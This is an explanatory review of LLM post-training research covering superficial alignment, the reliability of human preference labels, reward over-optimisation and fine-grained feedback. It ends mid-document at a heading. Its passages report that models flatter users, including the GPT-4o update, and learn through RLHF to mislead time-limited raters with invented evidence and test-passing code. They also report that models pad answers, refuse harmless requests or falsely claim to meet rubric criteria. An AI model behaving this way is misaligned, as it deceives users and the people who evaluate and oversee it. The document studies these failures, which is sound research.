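The team concludes that fine-tuning for reasoning helps a model take in new knowledge. The table supports this better for facts in the prompt than for facts learned through SFT. Putting the fact in the prompt added 22 points to the base model's score and 44 to the fine-tuned model's, which is a substantial difference on 100 questions. Further SFT added 25 points to the base model's score and 28 to the fine-tuned model's, a difference too small to mean much. Most of the fine-tuned model's lead after that training existed before it had seen the new facts.

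Both models also learned facts missing from their pretraining text, so not all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. LIMA says "almost entirely", which is consistent with a model learning a few hundred news items later.

### Changing only the output layer

A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The final layer, a single matrix, converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as knowledge that can be added by changing this matrix alone. Such a change can affect which words the model picks but not how it processes the text.

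Training only the final matrix of Llama-2-7B to reproduce the token probabilities of Llama-2-7b-chat removed all the toxic and unsafe answers that the tests detected in the base model, as Meta's full training had done. On GSM8K, the base model scored 3.7%, the version with the new matrix 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the new matrix recovered an average of 58% of the chat models' improvement on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA.

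In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330, a total of $694. The base model added the prices per dozen and left out the quantities. With the new matrix, the model began "To find the total cost" and worked out each amount correctly, but added them up to $894. The chat model wrote a similar solution and got the right total. In this example, the new matrix added step-by-step working, which improved the answer a lot, but it didn't make the final sum correct.

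The difference between the safety and reasoning results may partly reflect how each was tested. A model can avoid a harmful answer by opening with a refusal, and the new matrix matched the chat model almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens. A maths solution needs the right tokens much later in the response, where the match was worse.

Changing one layer is also a questionable test of how much a model has to learn. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a change to the final matrix is superficial, even though that matrix has about 131 million parameters in Llama-2-7B. Morris and colleagues recovered most of the available gain on GSM8K with a Qwen model by training only 13 parameters, and training a single parameter added about 4 points. Because those parameters affected the model's internal layers, this much smaller change counts as deep. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that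 knowledge isn't deep merely because it can't be extracted through the final matrix.

### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to measure superficiality in bits. They define a task by its possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. In GSM8K, the inputs are school maths problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target on average:

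C(T, δ) = min {length(P) : average score of P ≥ δ}

A program that solved 90% of GSM8K problems from scratch would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can use the weights θ of a pretrained model for free. The conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help. It counts only what has to be added to the model. The difference,

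C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the information that the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks have a high complexity without a pretrained model and a low one with it.

This definition puts the different kinds of evidence on one scale. A short program can contain a prompt that it places before each question, a few training examples on which it fine-tunes the model before answering, or the parameters of an already trained LoRA adapter, at 16 bits each. The team compresses prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. The program's length includes the Python script but not standard software libraries.

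No method can find the shortest possible program for every task, so the team built many programs of each kind and recorded the best score at each length. Prompts mostly scored highest at short lengths, stored examples at medium lengths, and adapters at long lengths.

The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K by themselves. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. For English to French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits, so if these programs used prompts, the examples in them took up less than 700 bits.

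Higher scores required longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score, 68.5%. With random weights instead of pretrained ones, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K.

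After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits makes little difference. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needs a program about 500 times that length to do its best on GSM8K, while the post-trained model comes close to its best with a few instructions. Post-training moved the information about how to do the task into the weights.

These results are also consistent with those of Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model can reach a good score with very little added information and still need much more to reach its best score. Even 25 million bits is only about 3 megabytes, while Olmo3-7B's pretraining text came to roughly 24 terabytes.

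### What the program lengths leave out

Every program length is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist. The bound is clearly loose for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, which reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the space needed to store all its fine-tuned parameters. The compressed fine-tuning data took up only 30 million bits. A program could store that data and repeat the fine-tuning, which should produce the same parameters from a program over a thousand times shorter. The gigabytes of added information that a pretrained model can seem to need therefore depend more on the method of storage than on the model.

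The lengths also don't measure the work of finding the program. A safe's combination may be only six digits, or 20 bits, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Morris and colleagues needed 90,000 rollouts and an answer key to find the values of 13 parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained some of their GSM8K adapters on 395,000 examples but counted only the finished adapter towards the program's length. A developer who has to pay for those examples can't conclude from the adapter's size that the task was easy to teach.

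The drop in length after post-training has other possible causes. The post-training data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, which were also used in the test. The team acknowledges that this could explain part of the drop. The pretrained versions also came from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training. For Olmo3-7B, mid-training and long-context training added 150 billion tokens, and its mathematics scores rose sharply during mid-training. Some of the apparent effect of post-training probably came from these intermediate stages.

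The definition also requires that the task be complex without a pretrained model, which the team has no good way to measure. Randomly initialised models fail on GSM8K, which makes it plausible that GSM8K meets this requirement, but their failure doesn't show how many bits pretraining contributed.

### The version that survives

The evidence suggests that when pretraining has covered a task well, a strong base model needs little added information to do it well, often between a few hundred bytes and a few megabytes. This applies to school maths, translation between English and French, and following simple formatting rules, all of which have plenty of related text on the web.

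A few examples are enough only for style and moderate scores. A prompt can often replace fine-tuning for a single ordinary question, but prompting did worse in conversations and with most newer models. Both limits are compatible with the claim that fine-tuning adds little information, because a short program may still be hard to find, and a fixed prompt is only one of many short programs.

Much of the fine-tuned behaviour was "already in" the base model if the phrase means that a small change could bring it out, but far less of it was there if the phrase means that the model would do it when a user asked.

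The weakest part of the hypothesis is the idea that fine-tuning teaches only a format. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The two models that added up the price of the pastries also used nearly the same format but reached different totals.

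## How reliable are human preferences as a training signal?

Post-training can change a model's behaviour a lot with little information, so the accuracy of that information matters. In RLHF it comes from people who compare answers, and two people who see the same pair often choose differently. Some of this disagreement cancels out over many comparisons. The rest makes the reward model a less accurate measure of what people want, and reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the error.

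### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found similar rates for comparisons of summaries. Its raters agreed with one another 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least skilled raters to about 85% for the easiest comparisons and most skilled raters. Agreement among the researchers reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other.

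Newer datasets with better-qualified raters show similar results. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. Two experts judging the same pair of reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and all the experts who judged a pair agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The task was hard by design, because the team kept only the best two reports for each question. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, all three raters agreed on 39% of items. They chose from four labels instead of two, so random choices would have produced full agreement on only 6%.

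People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored information about them and one that did not. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%.

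### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that one answer in each pair is really better, and that every rater picks it with probability a. Two independent raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at the rate

g = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = (1 + √(2g − 1))/2. For g = 0.73, a is 0.84, so each rater is wrong about 16% of the time.

If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, a perfect label gives 1 bit of information about which is better. A label that is right with probability a gives 1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability a. At 84% accuracy that is 0.37 bits, so a developer needs nearly three such labels to get as much information as one perfect label gives.

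| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each rater | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 0.23 bits |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |
| 77% | 87% | 0.44 bits |
| 85% | 92% | 0.59 bits |
| 95% | 97% | 0.83 bits |

These figures assume that every pair has a better answer, that raters err independently, and that all raters and all pairs have the same error rate. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if they always agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Adding raters would then not help, because the pairs they disagree on would have no better answer.

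The summarisation data helps distinguish between these two explanations. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers were equally accurate and erred independently, agreement should have risen to 78%. If all disagreement came from random choices, it would have stayed at 72%. Most disagreement about these summaries therefore looks like ordinary error. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that raters and researchers share, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

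A perfect reward model would predict 84% of individual labels under the first explanation but only 73% under the second. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their raters, the models predicted 72.4% of those raters' choices and 69.6% of the other raters' choices. The small gap suggests that the models had learned preferences common to both groups, but it doesn't show whether those preferences were good.

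### Mistakes, tastes and missing opinions

Two raters may disagree because one overlooked an error, such as a false date, because they want different things from an answer, or because neither has a settled preference and the task requires them to choose. More careful checking would reduce disagreements caused by mistakes, but not the other two kinds.

Raters often seem to differ in taste when they judge answers to open-ended requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these pairs, answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and similar faults contributed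 to only 14% and 24%.

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Either could be better for a particular user. Other disagreements were about values. When asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model rejected the idea and another listed some. Zhang and colleagues classified the causes of disagreement by hand and agreed with each other only moderately, so the percentages are rough.

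Standard reward models don't capture such divisions. The team trained one on MultiPref's majority labels, and it gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning where raters clearly agreed and still gave it 66% where most raters had called a tie. It was about as confident on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label made the model less confident overall but no better at telling these two kinds of pair apart. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each answer was much better at distinguishing them.

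Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever they notice first. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these constructed preferences as weak evidence of what someone values, and non-attitudes as no evidence.

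Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" both 87 and 54, perhaps because neutrality can seem either fair or evasive. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages don't show how many preference labels are meaningless, because they cover only a few cases chosen for their inconsistency and the researchers inferred the causes from the content.

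The same team studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who scores almost every prompt 100 is very consistent, so the filter may favour strict raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

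### Are 39% of labels wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of noise, about 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Anthropic released this public dataset in 2022, and crowd workers labeled it by comparing answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples.

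That is twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, which suggests that the team split each pair and labelled the preferred answer good and the rejected one bad. Splitting a pair discards the comparison, so the rejected answer will look mislabelled if both are good, and the preferred answer will if both are poor. Estimates for other datasets fit this explanation. The method flagged 48% of SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 4% of HelpSteer and 6% of UltraFeedback, where raters scored each answer separately.

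The accuracy of reward models also makes a 39% error rate in the labels implausible. If that many labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of held-out labels. Anthropic's larger reward models matched roughly 70%.

The preference labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would be wrong 37% of the time. The reward models' accuracy fits the 25% figure better.

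### Which errors average out

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and careless raters flip a random share e of the labels. The labels favour A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. As long as e is below one half, the labels still favour the same answer, but by a smaller margin. A developer can compensate for this noise by collecting more comparisons.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a bias that raters share, and it makes the wrong choice look more certain. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the longer but worse of two answers, a majority of 101 raters will pick it about 98% of the time.

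Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could bias raters in the same direction. For example, raters who also label distressing content might start to prefer strong emotional reassurance. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet. If raters' errors were correlated, extra labels would also add less information. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 labels on the same pair would be about as informative as nine independent ones.

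The evidence for a bias towards length is much stronger. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained models with a reward based only on answer length, and this reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their tests. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, but a reward model that has learned to reward length will also reward padding. MultiPref shows that individual raters differ widely on the right length, so the average preference for long answers suits some users badly.

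A confident tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor answers that sound certain, whether or not they are right.

### How optimisation makes errors worse

A reward model's score combines an answer's true quality with some error, so choosing the answers with the highest scores also selects for errors in their favour. At first, quality usually improves along with the score. But if, for example, the reward model's training answers were mostly under 300 words and the longer ones were better, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond 300 words, where they start to ramble. A policy that moves from 300 to 600 words would get a higher reward for worse answers. Researchers call this reward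 over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised a policy against a smaller model and scored the results with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's rose, levelled off and then fell.

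Part of the study used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of answers without any training, and the size of the change has a simple formula. For each possible answer, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and ln u averages −1/n. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which gives

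KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. At n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats, so best-of-n can't move far from the original policy without an enormous number of samples. The formula ignores ties between answers, which would make the divergence smaller.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score changed roughly as

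best-of-n: d(c − k·d)

reinforcement learning: d(c − k·ln d)

The constant c describes the initial gain, and k describes how quickly the smaller model's errors overtake it. Both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = c/2k and returns to its starting level at d = c/k. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the true score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

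The study used the 6-billion-parameter judge as the standard of correctness, so it measured only the errors that arise when one model learns from another's labels. When people provide the labels, their biases add further errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found the same pattern in models trained without a separate reward model, using DPO and two related methods. Quality often began to fall before the models had trained on all the comparisons once.

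Another approach is to train several reward models and score each answer by the lowest reward any of them gives it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested this in Gao's set-up with 25% of labels flipped. The method almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n, and with a small KL penalty it also prevented it in reinforcement learning. Random flips are the easy case, though, because each model makes different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that a policy can still exploit errors that all the reward models share. If every model has learned from the same raters to favour long answers, even the lowest score will be too high for a padded answer.

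### Flattery and persuasion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants and found it in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and abandoned correct answers.

The team then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, where agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Some raters and an Anthropic reward model also preferred a convincing answer that confirmed a misconception over a correct one. RLHF wasn't the only source of the problem, since a model the team tracked was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

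Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for agreement. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its reward is 0.2 higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the agreeing one 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues have analysed this mechanism mathematically. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of the result, training increases or decreases agreement depending on whether the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view tend to receive a higher learned reward than its other answers.

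In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the update did well in automatic tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Because the update combined several changes, the account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

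RLHF can also make wrong answers harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge answers about a long text or solutions to programming problems. The training rewards approximated the judgement of people with limited time. People judged the models' answers correct more often after reinforcement learning, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the questions about texts and 18% for programming. The models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read. Raters had little time for hard material, so the increase may be smaller where they can check answers properly.

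### Less varied answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared SFT and RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in training, but their answers to the same prompt were much more alike than those of SFT models. This similarity is a problem for someone who wants ten ideas for a story, though it is harmless when a question has one right answer.

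The RLHF objective causes part of the loss of diversity. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is low, the optimal policy nearly always gives the answer that most raters prefer, even if the majority is small. Two answers with exactly equal rewards would keep their original proportions, but raters may favour familiar wording, which would make such ties unlikely.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) gives a formula for this preference. Suppose the reward includes an extra α·log π₀(y|x), which favours answers the starting model already finds probable. Among answers of equal quality, the optimal policy is then proportional to

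π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose a story has two equally good openings, with probabilities of 60% and 40% in the starting model. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the first opening's probability rises to 92%. The paper also reports a way to recover some variety without retraining. Asking a model to list several answers with their probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, so the model had evidently kept some of its variety.

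### Better instructions and better raters

InstructGPT's contractors had training, detailed written instructions and a chat room for questions, but agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Researchers who compared summaries agreed much more often after discussing them, but discussing hundreds of thousands of pairs would take far too long, and colleagues may persuade each other of something false. Instructions can also change what the labels measure. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so their reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the result.

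Developers can also ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on strong preferences, because weak ones were less stable over three days. This left 291 of the 673 pairs in which raters had a preference. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, removed MultiPref's least confident labels before training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. The model's win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, but showed no clear gain on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. There, the raw win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, while the length-corrected rate rose from 35.6% to 36.1%.

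Expert raters should be better at spotting errors in their own field, but they don't necessarily agree more often. The experts that Lv and colleagues hired agreed about as often as InstructGPT's contractors. The experts were judging longer and more closely matched texts, though, so the similar rates don't show that expertise was useless. Agreement is also a poor measure of an expert's main advantage, spotting errors, because two laypeople who miss the same error still agree.

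### Model judges

A language model can compare answers far more cheaply than a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained one summarisation model on a language model's preferences and another on human preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, and the second model's 73% of the time. For summaries, AI feedback was almost as useful as human feedback.

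Agreement between model judges and people varies a lot. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 prompts and found that humans agreed with one another almost 80% of the time. They agreed with model judges about as often, and in one case 90% of the time. *HREF* (2024) covers 11 kinds of task and found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human raters 65% of the time on average, and 66% when it could also see a human-written answer.

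Model judges in the *TaP* comparison agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This makes their labels repeatable, but it isn't evidence that the labels are accurate. Judges with similar training data may favor the same style, and averaging their labels doesn't remove a bias they share.

Personal preferences are especially hard for language model judges to predict. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, users preferred the answer that drew on their stored information 39% of the time and the one without it 42% of the time, under ordinary instructions. A language model given the same information predicted users' strong preferences with 59.6% accuracy, little better than always picking the more popular option, and it chose the personalised answer much too often. A simple model with 12 features, trained on other users' judgements, reached 72.8%. Even a few hundred human labels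 can therefore supply information that a general-purpose judge lacks.

### Weighting raters by reliability

If some raters are more accurate than others, the more accurate raters' labels should count for more. Huang and colleagues estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. They first guess the true preference for every pair and calculate how often each rater agrees with those guesses. They then revise the guesses, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeat until the estimates settle. Pairs that come out as ties are not used for training. On MultiPref, the method raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%.

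The remaining pairs count for more in training when reliable raters agree. If H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, the weight is

½ · (1 + tanh(1 − H))

A pair on which raters agree unanimously has a weight of 0.88, and one with a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51, so divided votes still have considerable influence.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each model's answers against GPT-4's. All results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 30.3% before preference training. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting model.

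| Method and data | Ordinary majority labels | With reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on MultiPref | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| SimPO on MultiPref | 60.5% | 63.3% |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| SimPO on HelpSteer2 | 28.6% | 40.3% |

On HelpSteer2, training on ordinary majority labels made the model worse than no preference training, and weighting reversed the loss. For DPO on MultiPref, most of the gain came from the revised labels and a smaller part from the weights. But weighting slightly worsened the Arena-Hard results of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with DPO on MultiPref. Huang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, using only automatic judges.

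The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference. If one rater consistently prefers short answers while the others prefer long ones, that rater will look unreliable, and the method will reduce their influence. So although the method can remove careless errors, it strengthens any bias that most raters share.

### Fresh comparisons

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such answers. Developers can collect comparisons of the policy's current outputs, retrain the reward model on them and continue reinforcement learning with it. Ouyang and colleagues did this, but most of their comparisons still came from SFT models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models about once a week. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowd workers preferred the model whose training included comparisons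 from these later rounds.

Later comparisons tend to supply less information than early ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports agreement of only about 65% on the hardest pairs, in which both answers came from the same reinforcement-learning policy. By the earlier formula, a label on such a pair carries 0.23 bits. It can still be more useful than a clearer label on an old pair, because it concerns mistakes that the current policy makes.

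Fresh labels correct errors only if raters recognise them. A rater who notices that a 600-word answer is padded can train the reward model to stop rewarding it. The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update also came from people using recent models, and there were far more of them than paid raters could provide. According to OpenAI, the ratings still favoured agreeable answers because many users liked the flattery.

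## Does more detailed feedback teach a model more?

Suppose a user asks who has led South Africa since 1994, and a model answers in ten sentences. Nine are true, but one says that Jacob Zuma is the current president. If a rater gives the whole answer a low score, the score doesn't show the training algorithm which sentence caused it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, assigns the same credit to every token in an answer. If the answer's reward is below its group's average, GRPO makes all ten sentences less probable, including the nine true ones. This should average out over many answers, but more are needed when answers are long. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of being false, and each false sentence lowers the answer's reward by one point. The sentence about Zuma lowers the reward by 1, while chance errors in the other nine sentences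 add variation with a standard deviation of 0.9. In an answer of 100 sentences, the standard deviation from the other 99 is 3.0, so isolating the effect of one sentence takes about 11 times as many answers.

A mark on the false sentence removes this noise, because the algorithm can then make only that sentence less probable. The marks don't have to be perfect. If a rater marks the false sentence half the time and a random true one otherwise, the false sentence gets 50% of the marks and each true one about 6%. Biases that raters share do more harm, as they do in comparisons. If raters tend to mark sentences with unfamiliar names, the model will learn to leave out unfamiliar names. Finer feedback therefore helps only if the grader is right, at least on average, about the smaller units.

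### Several scores for one answer

The simplest refinement is to judge the whole answer on several criteria. A rubric for the South African question might require the answer to name every president, give correct dates and use no more than ten sentences. Rules or a language model acting as judge score the answer on each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 have described rubric-like criteria in their training or data preparation.

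Combining the scores into one number loses much of the detail. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) discusses two ways to combine them. If an answer earns a reward only for meeting every criterion, rewards are rare. A model that meets each of five criteria 60% of the time, independently, meets all five 8% of the time, so about half of all groups of eight answers earn no reward. If the reward is the share of criteria met, an answer that is too long and an answer with a wrong date can get the same score, so the score doesn't show what to change.

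To keep the detail, the team trains a small language model to predict which tokens are responsible for meeting or breaking each criterion. Its training data includes good answers that another model has rewritten to break one criterion with as few changes as possible. For each criterion, a token's reward is its predicted relevance, between 0 and 1, made negative if the answer breaks the criterion. If an answer contains a formula and a criterion bans them, the penalty falls mainly on the formula.

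The algorithm compares each token's reward with the average for the same answer, so a criterion that concerns nearly every token, such as tone, produces almost no token-level signal. The team adds the token-level signal to the ordinary score for the whole answer, and reports that a model trained on both follows instructions better than one trained with SFT or DPO.

Rubrics also give a model more to exploit. Shan and Shao describe models that pad their answers to look complete, refuse harmless requests to score well on safety, or claim to have met a criterion without doing so. Automatic judgements on such criteria agree only moderately with human ones, even with detailed descriptions of each score.

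### Marked passages

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested feedback that marks specific errors. Crowd workers marked three kinds of error in long answers to questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; sentences with false or unverifiable claims; and information missing from the answer as a whole. The team trained a separate reward model for each kind. During reinforcement learning, the language model received a relevance reward after each part of a sentence, a factual reward after each sentence and a completeness reward at the end of the answer.

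Workers took about six minutes per question whether they marked errors or compared four answers, and they earned an average of $1.65 either way. The model trained on marked errors made fewer errors of each kind than the one trained on comparisons. In another experiment, the reward came from an automatic toxicity classifier instead of people. Training GPT-2 with one score for the whole text lowered its toxicity from 0.19 to 0.13, while training it with a score for each sentence lowered it to 0.08.

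The completeness reward is necessary because an answer made of good sentences can still be a bad answer. If every true sentence earns one point and every false one loses a point, the answer about South Africa's presidents scores 8, while 20 trivial but true statements about the country would score 20. Averaging the points over sentences would instead favour a single safe sentence. Wu and colleagues found that their relevance reward favoured short answers and their completeness reward long ones, so changing the relative weights of these rewards changed the length of the answers. Shan and Shao conclude that denser rewards can speed up learning but miss overall quality, and that many systems combine them with a reward for the whole answer.

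### Graded steps

A mathematical solution is a series of steps, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether each solution's final answer was right, which a program could check.

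To compare the reward models, the team had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH. The solution that the step-trained reward model scored highest was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% for the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step labels. A smaller experiment did isolate it, using labels from a large reward model instead of people, and step labels still worked better. Choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

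These results concern picking among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy can move towards steps that the reward model wrongly approves of. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, the policy learns to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking answers but not worth the added compute and complexity in large-scale reinforcement learning, so it relied on automatic checks of final answers. The account is brief and gives no figures for the losses.

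### Finer scores from judgements of whole answers

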